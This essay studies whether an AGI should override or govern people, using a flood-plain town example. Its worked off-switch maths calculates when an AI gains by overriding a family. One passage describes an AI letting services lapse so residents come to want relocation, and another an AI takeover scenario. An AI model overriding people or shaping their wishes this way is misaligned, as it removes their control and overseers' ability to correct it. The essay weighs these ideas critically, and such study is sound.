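Whichever target an AI serves, it will sometimes be unsure which action serves that target best, and the person concerned may know better. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good or bad the action would be for her.

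If a person always decides correctly whether to stop a robot, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting without it, because she will stop only the actions that are bad for her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. If she makes mistakes, waiting can be worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. In their model, the robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain that the action is good for the person, and when her decisions follow her interests more closely.

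A simplified version with numbers shows where the line falls. The AI is considering whether to move one family off the flood plain. Moving is worth +10 to them with probability p, and −10 otherwise. If the AI asks them first, they make a mistake with probability e, by agreeing to a bad move or refusing a good one. The expected values are:

- Acting alone: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- Deferring: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

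Acting alone is better when e is greater than 1 − p, the chance that the AI is wrong about the move. The AI therefore gains by overriding the family whenever they are more likely to be wrong than it is.

The family may also value deciding for themselves, however the decision turns out. If that is worth v, deferring yields 10p − 10e + v, and the AI overrides them only when e is greater than 1 − p + v/10. The table compares two levels of confidence for a family that makes a mistake one time in five.

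| AI's confidence (p) | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring, e = 0.2 | AI overrides if e is above | The same threshold if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 7.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Suppose an AI can either move a family without asking or ask them and follow their answer. Moving is worth 10 if it is good for them and −10 if it is bad, staying is worth 0, and the family is wrong about which is better two times in ten. If the AI is 60% sure that moving is good for them, it should ask, because asking has an expected value of 4 and moving them without asking has an expected value of 2. At 95%, moving them without asking is worth 9 and asking is worth only 7.5, so the AI should move them unless it also gives some value, v, to their deciding for themselves. With v = 2, asking is worth 9.5 and the AI should ask. It would still move a family that was wrong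 three times in ten, unless v were above 2.5. Once v reaches 10p, where p is the AI's confidence that moving is good, the AI never overrides a family, however often they make mistakes.

Much therefore depends on who sets v. An AI that set v itself could justify almost any amount of interference by deciding that people don't much mind it. London and Heidari would object to the calculation itself, because it puts a family's control over their own lives on the same scale as a dry basement. And if people simply have a right to decide, better judgement may not entitle the AI to overrule them, however large the benefit.

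### Overconfidence and other gaps in the model

The most serious gap is that p is the AI's own estimate. Suppose it gives each move of this kind a 95% chance of turning out well, but only 70% do. It overrides the family because it expects acting alone to be worth 9 and deferring to be worth 7.5. In fact, acting alone is worth 4 and deferring 5, so the AI makes the family worse off even though it follows the rule. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

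In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied one way such overconfidence arises. In their setup, a robot receives a series of orders from someone who sometimes gives the wrong one, and uses the orders to infer what she cares about. If its model of her is accurate, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns more, it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly.

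They then simulated a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about. The robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had always followed orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model instead made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than it would have by always following orders.

An AI would make the first kind of error if it tracked deaths, repair bills and incomes on the flood plain but left out the cemetery and the evenings people spend fishing together. It would be too sure that moving was right, and it would take the residents' refusal as proof that they were bad at deciding. Both mistakes would make it more likely to override them.

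Milli and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether they make sense under its model of the person. If too many don't, it concludes that the model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The simulated people were only random numbers and a formula for making mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how a real AI would treat real people, but they support the recommendation that, for now, machines should err on the side of obedience.

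The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's interests only from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. An AGI with access to everyone's medical records and messages would have many such sources. The worked example also treats a wrong move and a missed chance to move as equally bad, although a family that the AI wrongly leaves in place can move next year, while a family that it wrongly moves may find that the AI has demolished their house. The example covers only one household, but the town has three thousand people who disagree with one another and have different error rates.

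Declining an order is a smaller step than acting against someone's wishes. An AI might refuse to build a nursery in a basement that floods, but the parents could still build it themselves. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe. But machines are sometimes wrong, so operators should sometimes reject a refusal, which they can do only if they are still able to overrule the machine.

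### Wishes that a ruler can shape

In both robot models, the person's values stay fixed while the robot learns about them. London and Heidari also treat people's values as fixed and leave changes in them for later work. A ruler that controlled schools, housing and the news could change those values.

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. In Aesop's fable, the fox cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. People who have never had a decent hospital may stop wanting one, and a ruler can then satisfy them without building one.

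A better levee on the flood plain might cost hundreds of millions. The AI could instead let the bus service lapse, close the school when the head teacher retires, and put off repairs to the bridge. After ten years, most residents would ask to leave, and the AI would grant their request. It would have given them what they chose for a small fraction of the cost of the levee. If moving them were the more expensive option, the AI could bring up their children to believe that a short life by the river is better than a long one anywhere else.

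This could happen without the AI planning to manipulate anyone. If its builders scored it on how many wishes it satisfied, and it tried many policies, it would tend to keep those that led people to want things it could easily supply.

Judging what is good for people by their feelings gives them no protection, because people who have adapted to their situation may feel content. Informed choice is a better standard. The AI would have to ask whether the residents would still want to leave if they knew why the buses had stopped, and many of them would be furious to learn the reason. Even so, a ruler that had shaped people's standards since childhood could pass this test, because they would judge its conduct by those standards. A list of what is good for people is harder to corrupt, since a bad hospital is bad however cheerful its patients are, but someone has to defend the list to people who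 reject it.

People are often sensible to adapt their wishes to their circumstances. A painter who loses her sight and comes to love music has not been wronged, because nobody blinded her to make her easier to please. This suggests that the AI should get no credit for satisfying wishes it produced itself. That rule would be hard to apply to an AI that had governed for thirty years, because it would have influenced nearly every wish in the country, including the wish to keep it in charge.

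### What developers tell their models

AI companies currently tell their models not to take on this role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, puts humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. The October 2025 version rules out using the models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They should follow the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. One reason OpenAI gives is that it values human autonomy. Anthropic's constitution also weighs against this role, since it urges caution about irrevocable power.

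OpenAI tells its models not to do the override calculation. This avoids the risk of an overconfident p, but the result can be no better than the instructions, and someone other than the model has to look after the town.

Rules against paternalism are hard to write, even for a chatbot. The version of the Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues examined required the model to try to prevent imminent harm without overstepping, judging the person or prescribing a solution. The model was supposed to suggest precautions and offer generic advice. When they tested models on this rule, AI judges marked some answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life.

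Models also do not always follow their rules. Ahmed and colleagues gave test questions to models from several companies, then used each company's own models to judge whether the answers complied with that company's rules. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Anthropic's rules were those of 2023, so the scores do not measure today's systems. The researchers also chose questions to draw out both good and bad answers, so the models may break the rules less often in ordinary use.

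*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that avoiding harm is too modest an aim for AI. It compares AI safety to a psychology that studies only mental illness. A chatbot can obey a long list of prohibitions and still flatter people, distract them and leave them no better off. The paper calls for AI that actively supports flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction with life. It suggests that aiming at these goods might also prevent faults such as flattery, so developers would not have to fix each one after it had done damage. The paper's main evidence for this hypothesis is an analogy with psychology, where work on people's strengths has reduced psychiatric symptoms.

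Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's guidance could turn into paternalism, especially if the system has hidden values and pushes everyone towards the same few goals in the name of kindness. They propose letting people choose the goals themselves. For example, a resident of a flood plain might ask her AI to remind her every spring to look at houses on higher ground, because she knows she will put it off. They call this consented guidance, and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines her goals or enforces them. They also think that people who want an AI that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

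This works well for reminders, but they want communities as well as individuals to decide, and the two can disagree. Two thousand residents might choose an AI that helps them leave, while the other thousand might choose one that helps them stay. Both groups can have what they want until somebody has to decide whether to keep repairing the levee.

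## How an AI could direct what people do together

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and all three thousand residents want to get out. They can take the main road or an old road over the hill. Evacuation takes four hours if everyone uses the main road, but only two if half of them go over the hill. A driver who expects a jam on the main road may try the hill, but so may everybody else. The residents all want the same thing but can still fail to get it, because none of them knows what the others will do. An AGI could text each household which road to take. A driver who expected the others to follow their texts would gain nothing by ignoring hers, so the AGI would not have to threaten anyone.

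Keeping up the levee is harder. Every household wants it in good repair, but each does best if the others pay for the work, which economists call free riding. Shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems have a similar problem, and simple models predict that self-interested users will ruin them. Perolat and Beattie (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that real societies sometimes find stable ways to cooperate anyway. Elinor Ostrom pioneered the study of how users organise themselves to look after a shared resource, so a town with a bad levee does not necessarily need a guardian.

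Helping people reach an outcome they all want is hardly paternalistic. The stonecutters, for example, would all quit if the others did. But such help may be why many people would be glad to have an AGI in charge.

### Advice that pays to follow

Suppose two drivers reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can wait or go. If both wait, they lose a minute and then work out who crosses first. If only one goes, she does slightly better than if both had waited, and the other driver does worse. If both go, they crash. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

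| | Second driver waits | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The drivers would avoid a crash if they agreed in advance who goes, but strangers on a bridge have no way to agree, and neither wants to be the one who gets 2. If neither has a claim to go first, the stable solution is for each to choose at random, waiting two times in three. Each then gets about 4.67 on average, and they crash one time in nine.

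The mathematician Robert Aumann described in 1974 how an outside signal could improve on this. Suppose the AGI picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with a probability of one third, and tells each driver privately what to do. A driver whom it tells to go knows that the other driver has an instruction to wait, so she gets 7 by going and would get only 6 by waiting. A driver whom it tells to wait doesn't know what it told the other one, who is equally likely to be waiting or going. If the other driver obeys, her expected payoffs are:

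- Obeying: ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4
- Disobeying: ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5

Neither driver can gain by disobeying as long as the other obeys. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Each driver gets 5 on average, compared with 4.67 without the AGI, and they never crash. A traffic light works the same way, though more crudely, and most people stop at a red light when cross traffic is coming, even if no police are around.

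The AGI doesn't need police for this either, but people do need to trust it. A driver told to go should do so only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the other will wait. If a rumour spread that many people had stopped listening to the AGI, others would have good reason to stop as well. The instructions also have to stay private until the drivers have acted, because a driver who found out that the AGI had told both of them to wait would go. The AGI could publish the odds it uses, and people could check its record against them afterwards, but it could not be completely open at the time.

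### When obeying costs something

The two drivers would do better still if both always waited, because each would get 6. The AGI can't achieve this by advice alone, since a driver who is certain the other will wait can get 7 by going. But it can raise the probability that it tells both to wait from a third to a half, which lifts the average payoff to 5.25. A driver told to wait then expects 4.67 whether she obeys or not, so if the AGI raised the probability any further, she would do better by disobeying.

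Advice helps even less with the levee. Suppose four households have ten coins each, and every coin they spend on repairs prevents 1.6 coins' worth of damage, with the benefit shared equally among the four. If they all spend everything, each ends up with 16. If one household keeps its ten coins while the other three spend all of theirs, it ends up with 22. A household gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin it spends, so it does better to keep its money whatever the others do, and no private message about the others' plans can change that.

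An AGI that wanted the levee repaired would therefore need more than advice. It could punish households that don't pay, if it was willing to put in the resources to enforce this. It could change how people share the benefits, or influence who deals with whom. It could also hope that people would obey at their own expense because they trusted it or cared about their neighbours. Since 2022, researchers at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, have used games with real people to test AI systems that share out money and others that suggest partners.

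### AI planners in the laboratory

The levee example uses the numbers from one of these games. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four played ten rounds for real money. Each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received equal amounts, between two and ten coins each. When the rules divided the common fund equally, contributions fell over time.

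The researchers first trained software players to imitate how people behaved in the game. They then had an AI search for the rule for dividing the fund that would win the most votes from these imitations. Next, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and under one of three others, and voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division and 60.8% against a rule that returned each player's own contribution with growth. The third rule paid players according to the share of their coins they had contributed, so that two coins out of four counted as much as five out of ten. The AI's rule won 54.5% against it, but did not reliably beat it when the players' starting amounts were most unequal.

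The AI had found a rule much like this rival, except that it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them for every vote they won, but 63.3% of 244 new players preferred the AI's rule. Another version of the AI, trained on perfectly self-interested software players, did worse with real people. When players started with unequal amounts, this version paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group lost money.

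The voters had tried both rules before they chose, which real voters can seldom do. But the AI's only goal was to win votes, so the experiment is evidence that an AI can find a popular rule and provides little evidence about whether the rule is fair. Even a popular rule leaves some people on the losing side, and more than 45% of the votes went against the AI's rule when it faced its closest rival.

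The next experiment changed people's connections rather than their payoffs. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) put people in networks of 16 for 15 rounds. In each round, a player could either give every neighbour 0.1, at a cost of 0.05 per neighbour, or give nothing. An AI then recommended links to make or break, which players could accept or refuse. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had already raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% with simple bots that intervened in people's choice of partners.

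Groups in the newer experiment began with about 70% of players cooperating. In networks that never changed, the rate fell to 42.8% by the last round. It ended at 57.0% when the recommendations were random, and at 61.2% when a fixed rule grouped cooperators together and cut off the others. When the AI made the recommendations, the rate rose to 77.7% (208 people in 13 groups). The AI placed players who didn't cooperate in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and many of these players started cooperating too.

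Surprisingly, players who refused to cooperate still earned more on average than those who cooperated, and the AI never told anyone to cooperate. McKee and colleagues suggest that people's sense of fairness and wish to conform probably played a part. This is some evidence that a planner can get people to cooperate even against their self-interest, although the sacrifices were tiny. Participants spent about 26 minutes on the study and received an average of $11.79.

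In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI more control. It managed a pool of 200 units and decided how much to give each of four players in each of 40 rounds. Players kept as much as they wanted and returned the rest, which grew by 40% before going back into the pool. The game ended if the pool ran out. The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups.

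When a fixed rule gave everyone equal shares, players usually kept too much and the pool collapsed. Under a rule that gave players shares in proportion to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. The pool lasted longer, but no game under that rule ended with all four players still receiving money. The AI was stricter when the pool was low and more generous when it was full. It cut off players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a larger offer to draw them back in. Players' combined earnings were about 150% higher under the AI than under the proportional rule, and were more equally distributed.

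Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copied the main pattern in the AI's behavior, which was to share more equally when the pool was nearly full. The rule did about as well as the original AI. They retrained the AI, which then earned players somewhat more than the simple rule but divided the earnings less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

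The comparison had a flaw. The researchers explained to players how the simple rule worked, but told players under the AI only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. Players may have been responding to the explanation as much as to the rule. Still, the result matters for a paternalistic AGI because it would offer a similar promise, a sincere one to do what is best for people, and these players preferred a manager they could understand even though they earned a little less under it.

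McKee and colleagues also turned their AI's strategy into a simple rule, which worked about as well as the AI when they tested it with 224 new players. So in both cases people could have learned from the AI and then run things without it. Koster and colleagues likewise hope that AI will inform human policymakers rather than replace them. That may be harder if an AGI's best policies are too complicated for anyone to write down.

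*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses a less tidy setting, a game in which every member of a network is also a local pool of resources. It examines whether a planner can sustain cooperation there without controlling what individuals do.

### From players to residents

Participants who disliked one of these AI managers lost a few pounds at worst, so the results could overstate or understate how readily people would accept an AGI's plan when more is at stake. A resident of the flood plain, who could lose a house, might resist the plan much harder or cling to it more desperately.

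The games were also short, but when Koster and colleagues had some groups play three in a row under the AI, their earnings grew from one game to the next, so the effect did not depend on novelty. The effects of milder methods may wear off, however. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave players of a shared-resource game a default amount to take. A low default made people take less at first, but they soon drifted back to the level of players with no default. A high default made people take more, and its effect lasted longer.

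Players could also leave the 2025 resource game. When one did, Koster and colleagues discarded the group's data, which affected about 10% of games. Some of those players may have had a bad connection and others may have been fed up with the manager, but the results leave out both. An AGI governing a country would have to deal with the people who wanted to leave, and if it governed every country, they would have nowhere to go.

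The researchers also set the rules and decided whether the AI should maximise votes, cooperation or money. The players could not argue for a different goal, form a party or dismiss the manager. In the town, people disagree about the goal itself. A planner that maximised the residents' savings might empty the town, and the thousand who wanted to stay would object that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

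### Helping a group agree

An AGI could ask people what they want before it directs them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would agree if they could discuss things under ideal conditions.

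Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and the members themselves then ranked the leading statements. They criticised the winning statement, and the AI used their criticisms to write new versions.

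In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the others liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more when the researchers allowed for length. In other groups, 64% to 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after only reading one another's opinions.

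Goertzel's AI Nanny would estimate what a majority thought and act on it. The Habermas Machine also estimates what people think, but it then shows them the result and lets them correct it. However, its participants only had to approve a paragraph, which is easier than agreeing on, for example, who pays for a levee.

Whoever sets up the counting also has a good deal of influence. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the system at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion, but gave minorities too much weight after the round of criticism. They add that designers could deliberately change the counting rule to amplify minority views. In the town, a small adjustment could change whether the system reports that residents lean towards leaving or staying, and few residents would know about it. Tessler and colleagues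 want tools that continually check whether such a mediator is fair, and think it needs more technical and theoretical work before it can fulfil its promise.

Others doubt that a mediator should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think people should steer discussion towards agreement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* says AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. By contrast, *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them.

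### People who lose the vote

Some people will not get what they want, however well an AI mediates. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could strengthen it.

In one experiment, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half first talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions for 45 minutes. Separately, about half of all participants saw a display of other participants, arranged by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on a person to hear recordings of that person's experiences. Every participant then saw a decision that went against their own vote.

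People who used the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77), both fairly large effects for a study of this kind. Their stated willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, and that result was statistically uncertain. Their views on the policies hardly changed. So they seem to have accepted losing somewhat better without coming to think that the other side was right, and democracy depends on losers doing roughly that. However, the vote did not affect any actual minimum wage, so they had no real decision to abide by.

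The interview made people feel more heard, but the display then raised their trust less. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had spent 45 minutes explaining themselves may have felt more invested and taken the loss harder. The same could happen if an AGI consulted everyone at length before overruling them.

The decisions were also fake. The researchers had arranged for everyone to lose. The display used real people and recordings, but the researchers created a false majority by selecting profiles so that average support matched the result they had chosen. Participants therefore came to trust a process in which their votes made no difference. An AGI could use the same method to make people content with decisions it had already made. One participant suspected the percentages were false, but was reassured by hearing their own recording in the display. Another, who had not seen the display,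 said the process was "rigged".

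## What changes when compliance is forced or freely given

People who lost the vote in the minimum-wage experiment did not have to do anything afterwards, but residents of the flood plain would have to carry out the AGI's orders. Suppose it orders each of the town's thousand or so households to clear the drainage ditch on its land every month. Some will do it because they think the AGI has the right to ask, and others because it fines people who don't. Even if both groups clear their ditches, their reasons affect how much checking the AGI has to do, how well they do the work, and whether they tell it the truth.

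### A simple model

A household clears its ditch when

c ≤ pF + l

Here c is how much trouble the work is for the household, p is the chance that the AGI detects a blocked ditch, and F is the penalty. l is the weight the household gives to the AGI's perceived legitimacy, measured by how much trouble the household would accept for that reason alone.

Suppose c varies evenly from 0 to 10 across the town and the penalty is 20. If the AGI catches 10% of offenders, the expected penalty is 2. With l at 3, the half of households whose cost is 5 or less comply. If the AGI then puts up cameras and catches 25%, the resulting level of compliance depends on how the cameras affect l.

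| Detection (p) | Perceived legitimacy (l) | Highest cost at which people comply | Share complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| 25% | 3 | 8 | 80% |
| 25% | 1 | 6 | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

If people think as well of the AGI as before, compliance rises to 80%. If they resent the cameras so much that l drops to zero, compliance stays at 50%. In general, extra detection raises compliance only if l falls by less than the rise in the expected penalty, which is 3 here.

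The same 50% compliance would also fall by different amounts if inspections stopped for a month. With l at 3, households with costs up to 3 would clear their ditches even without a fine, so 30% of the town would carry on. Under the hated cameras, almost nobody would.

### Whether surveillance costs goodwill

The example assumes that surveillance destroys perceived legitimacy. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld ran the best-known experiment on a related question, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). A player in the role of worker had 120 points and could give any number of them to an employer, who received double that number. The employer could leave the worker free to choose or require a gift of at least 10. Workers gave 23 points on average when free and 17.5 when controlled, even though the requirement would make a selfish worker give 10 instead of nothing. Most of those who gave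 less under control said they took it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. When the minimum was 20, employers gained about as much from the selfish workers as they lost from the generous ones.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but often smaller. The entry for *The Hidden Costs of Control* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one repeat study, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), with a mixed outcome. They ran the experiment four more times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel out the gains. In the town, that would correspond to l falling from 3 to 1, so the cameras would still do some good. People also seem to resent control less when they see a good reason for it, such as protecting something the employer already owns.

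In *Adverse effects of control?*, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) studied control outside the laboratory. They introduced a control mechanism partway through a job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Performance fell on difficult tasks and stayed the same on simple ones. The drop came mainly from workers who had been putting in effort for reasons other than money. An AGI that watched everyone might therefore still get simple work done, such as clearing ditches, but lose the volunteers who had been working on harder problems, such as why a pump kept failing.

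None of these employers was a government, and the workers were judging how much a boss trusted them, which is not quite the same as judging whether a ruler has a right to rule. The experiments are still a reason to doubt that a ruler can increase p without changing l.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

The model also leaves out where a rule came from. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether a rule's origin matters with 276 Brown University students in groups of four. In each round, each student played another member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got 50 points, and if neither did, each got 40. If only one cooperated, that student got 10 and the other got 60, so not cooperating always earned more points, whatever the other student did. Cooperation fell from about 32% in the first round to 7% in the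 tenth.

The students then voted on a fine of 12 points for defecting against a cooperator. This would cut the defector's 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 for cooperating. In some groups the majority decided. In others, the computer ignored the votes, chose at random whether to impose the fine, and told the students that it had done so.

In the next round, 72% of students cooperated under a fine that their group had chosen, and 50% under one that the computer had imposed. Some of that gap arises because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who like to cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way:

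| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% cooperated | 58% cooperated |
| Voted against it | 41% cooperated | 42% cooperated |

Choosing the fine made its supporters much more cooperative but at first made no difference to its opponents. The opponents cooperated more a few rounds later, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but that effect faded. If the town behaved like these students, an AGI that won a vote on the ditches would get more help from the people who had agreed with it, while the rest would be as reluctant as before.

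A paternalist could find some support in the same experiment. The fine could make everyone better off, yet 47% voted against it. Students with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for it, and in a later review of such experiments, Pedro Dal Bó reports that support for efficient rules may depend on how well people understand their situation. An AGI would understand it better than they did and could impose the fine, but the fine would then raise cooperation by less. After adjusting for how people voted, Dal Bó and colleagues found that it raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer did. At least by this measure, imposing a good rule would still be better than losing a vote on it, though persuading people to vote for it would be better than either.

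Voting does not always have this effect, but Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, found it again in the 2010 data with a different method, which corrects for groups that pass a rule having more supporters of it. In simulations where voting changed nobody's behaviour, a plain comparison of chosen and imposed rules still showed an effect about 85% of the time, compared with less than 6% for their method.

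They then ran an experiment in which people added up two-digit numbers. Either the group or the computer decided whether to pay people for each correct answer. People did no better when the group chose. Nobody's pay depended on how hard the others worked, and the researchers suggest that voting may matter only when people have to anticipate what others will do. If that is right, consulting the town would help with the ditches, where one household's work is wasted if the neighbours downstream leave theirs blocked. It would help much less with an order to eat less salt.

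Some evidence also comes from real communities. Dal Bó and colleagues cite findings that farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and that Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. They warn that other differences between these places could explain both findings.

### Fair treatment and other people's obedience

Most people never vote on most of the rules they live under. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler asked why they follow those rules anyway. He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and spoke to about 800 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had a right to be obeyed reported breaking fewer laws, and this belief predicted their behaviour better than their estimate of the risk of getting caught. The belief depended more on whether officials had treated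 them fairly, by listening, acting neutrally and being polite, than on whether they had got what they wanted.

In terms of the model, l contributed more to compliance than pF did. But Tyler relied on people's own reports of their offences, and law-abiding people may think well of the police because they seldom have trouble with them. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in 2017 and concluded that it had not established that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. Tyler's finding may also be less reassuring when the official is an AGI, because it could easily listen patiently to every household for an hour and then do exactly what it had planned.

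The political scientist Margaret Levi added a factor the model leaves out, that people's compliance depends on what they think others are doing. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), she called paying taxes "quasi-voluntary" compliance because taxpayers choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. Levi argued that people keep choosing to pay as long as they believe that the ruler is keeping its side of the bargain and that others are paying too. The penalties serve partly to reassure honest taxpayers that others aren't taking advantage of them.

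This can reverse the effect of surveillance. Suppose l is no longer fixed at 3 but equals six times the share of households that comply. At 10% detection, half the town still complies, because l is then 6 × 0.5 = 3. If detection rises to 15% and nobody resents it, a few more households clear their ditches out of fear of the fine. Their neighbours see this and do the same, and compliance climbs to 75%, compared with 60% if l were fixed. If detection instead falls to 5%, compliance drops to 25%, compared with 40% if l were fixed.

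People who were already clearing their ditches could take the cameras as an insult, or as reassurance that everybody else was clearing theirs too. The evidence on voting suggests that reassurance is more likely where people already wanted the rule. Cameras that enforce a hated order to leave town would reassure hardly anyone.

### What force costs the ruler

Checking compliance takes resources. If the AGI relies on visits, inspecting 10% of a thousand households each month takes 100 visits, and inspecting 25% takes 250. If people accept its rule, it can inspect at the lower rate and use the resources saved on the levee.

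Forced compliance also tends to stop at whatever the ruler can measure. A household that clears its ditch only because a camera is watching will clear only the stretch the camera can see. The AGI cannot force someone to notice a damp patch on the levee at midnight and phone about it, because it cannot punish people for failing to report what it doesn't know they saw.

People who are afraid to refuse openly may refuse in secret. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James Scott described a Malaysian rice-farming village where poor farmers rarely confronted the authorities. Instead, they stalled, pretended to comply, and avoided much of an official religious tithe by declaring less land than they farmed. In the flood-plain town, a family the AGI had moved inland might keep its new flat tidy for inspections and sleep in a shed by the river.

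A few people may go further and damage the levee. A levee fails at its weakest point, so one angry household with a spade can undo the work of the other 999, even though average compliance is high. The AGI would have to guard the whole levee or make sure that very few people wanted to damage it.

In *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario*, Rama considers an AI ruler that wants only the common good and can enforce its decisions but may not harm anyone. She distinguishes between obedience to direct orders and conformity to social norms. Orders work quickly, but they take more effort to enforce and are more likely to provoke resistance, which could push the AI into breaking its commitment to non-violence. Norms need little enforcement because people keep one another in line, but the AI might have to wait a long time for results. Rama also expects complete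 conformity to lead to stagnation, because pointing out that something isn't working is a form of dissent.

### What frightened people hide

The economist Timur Kuran studied how a society's knowledge of itself changes when dissent is dangerous. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used "preference falsification" to mean misrepresenting one's wants under social pressure. For example, someone who hates a relocation plan might tell her neighbours that she supports it, which makes them a little more careful about what they say.

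A ruler may then get almost no warning of trouble. In an example adapted from Kuran, ten people privately oppose the AGI, but most will protest openly only once they see enough others doing so. One protests regardless, two need to see two protesters, six need to see three, four, five, six, seven and eight respectively, and the last never protests. At first only one person protests, and the AGI seems popular. Then something annoys one of the two people waiting for two protesters, and she now needs to see only one. She joins, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting, even though only one person's attitude has changed slightly.

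Kuran thought the East European revolutions of 1989 worked this way. He cites a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The secret police had many informers but did not save the regime.

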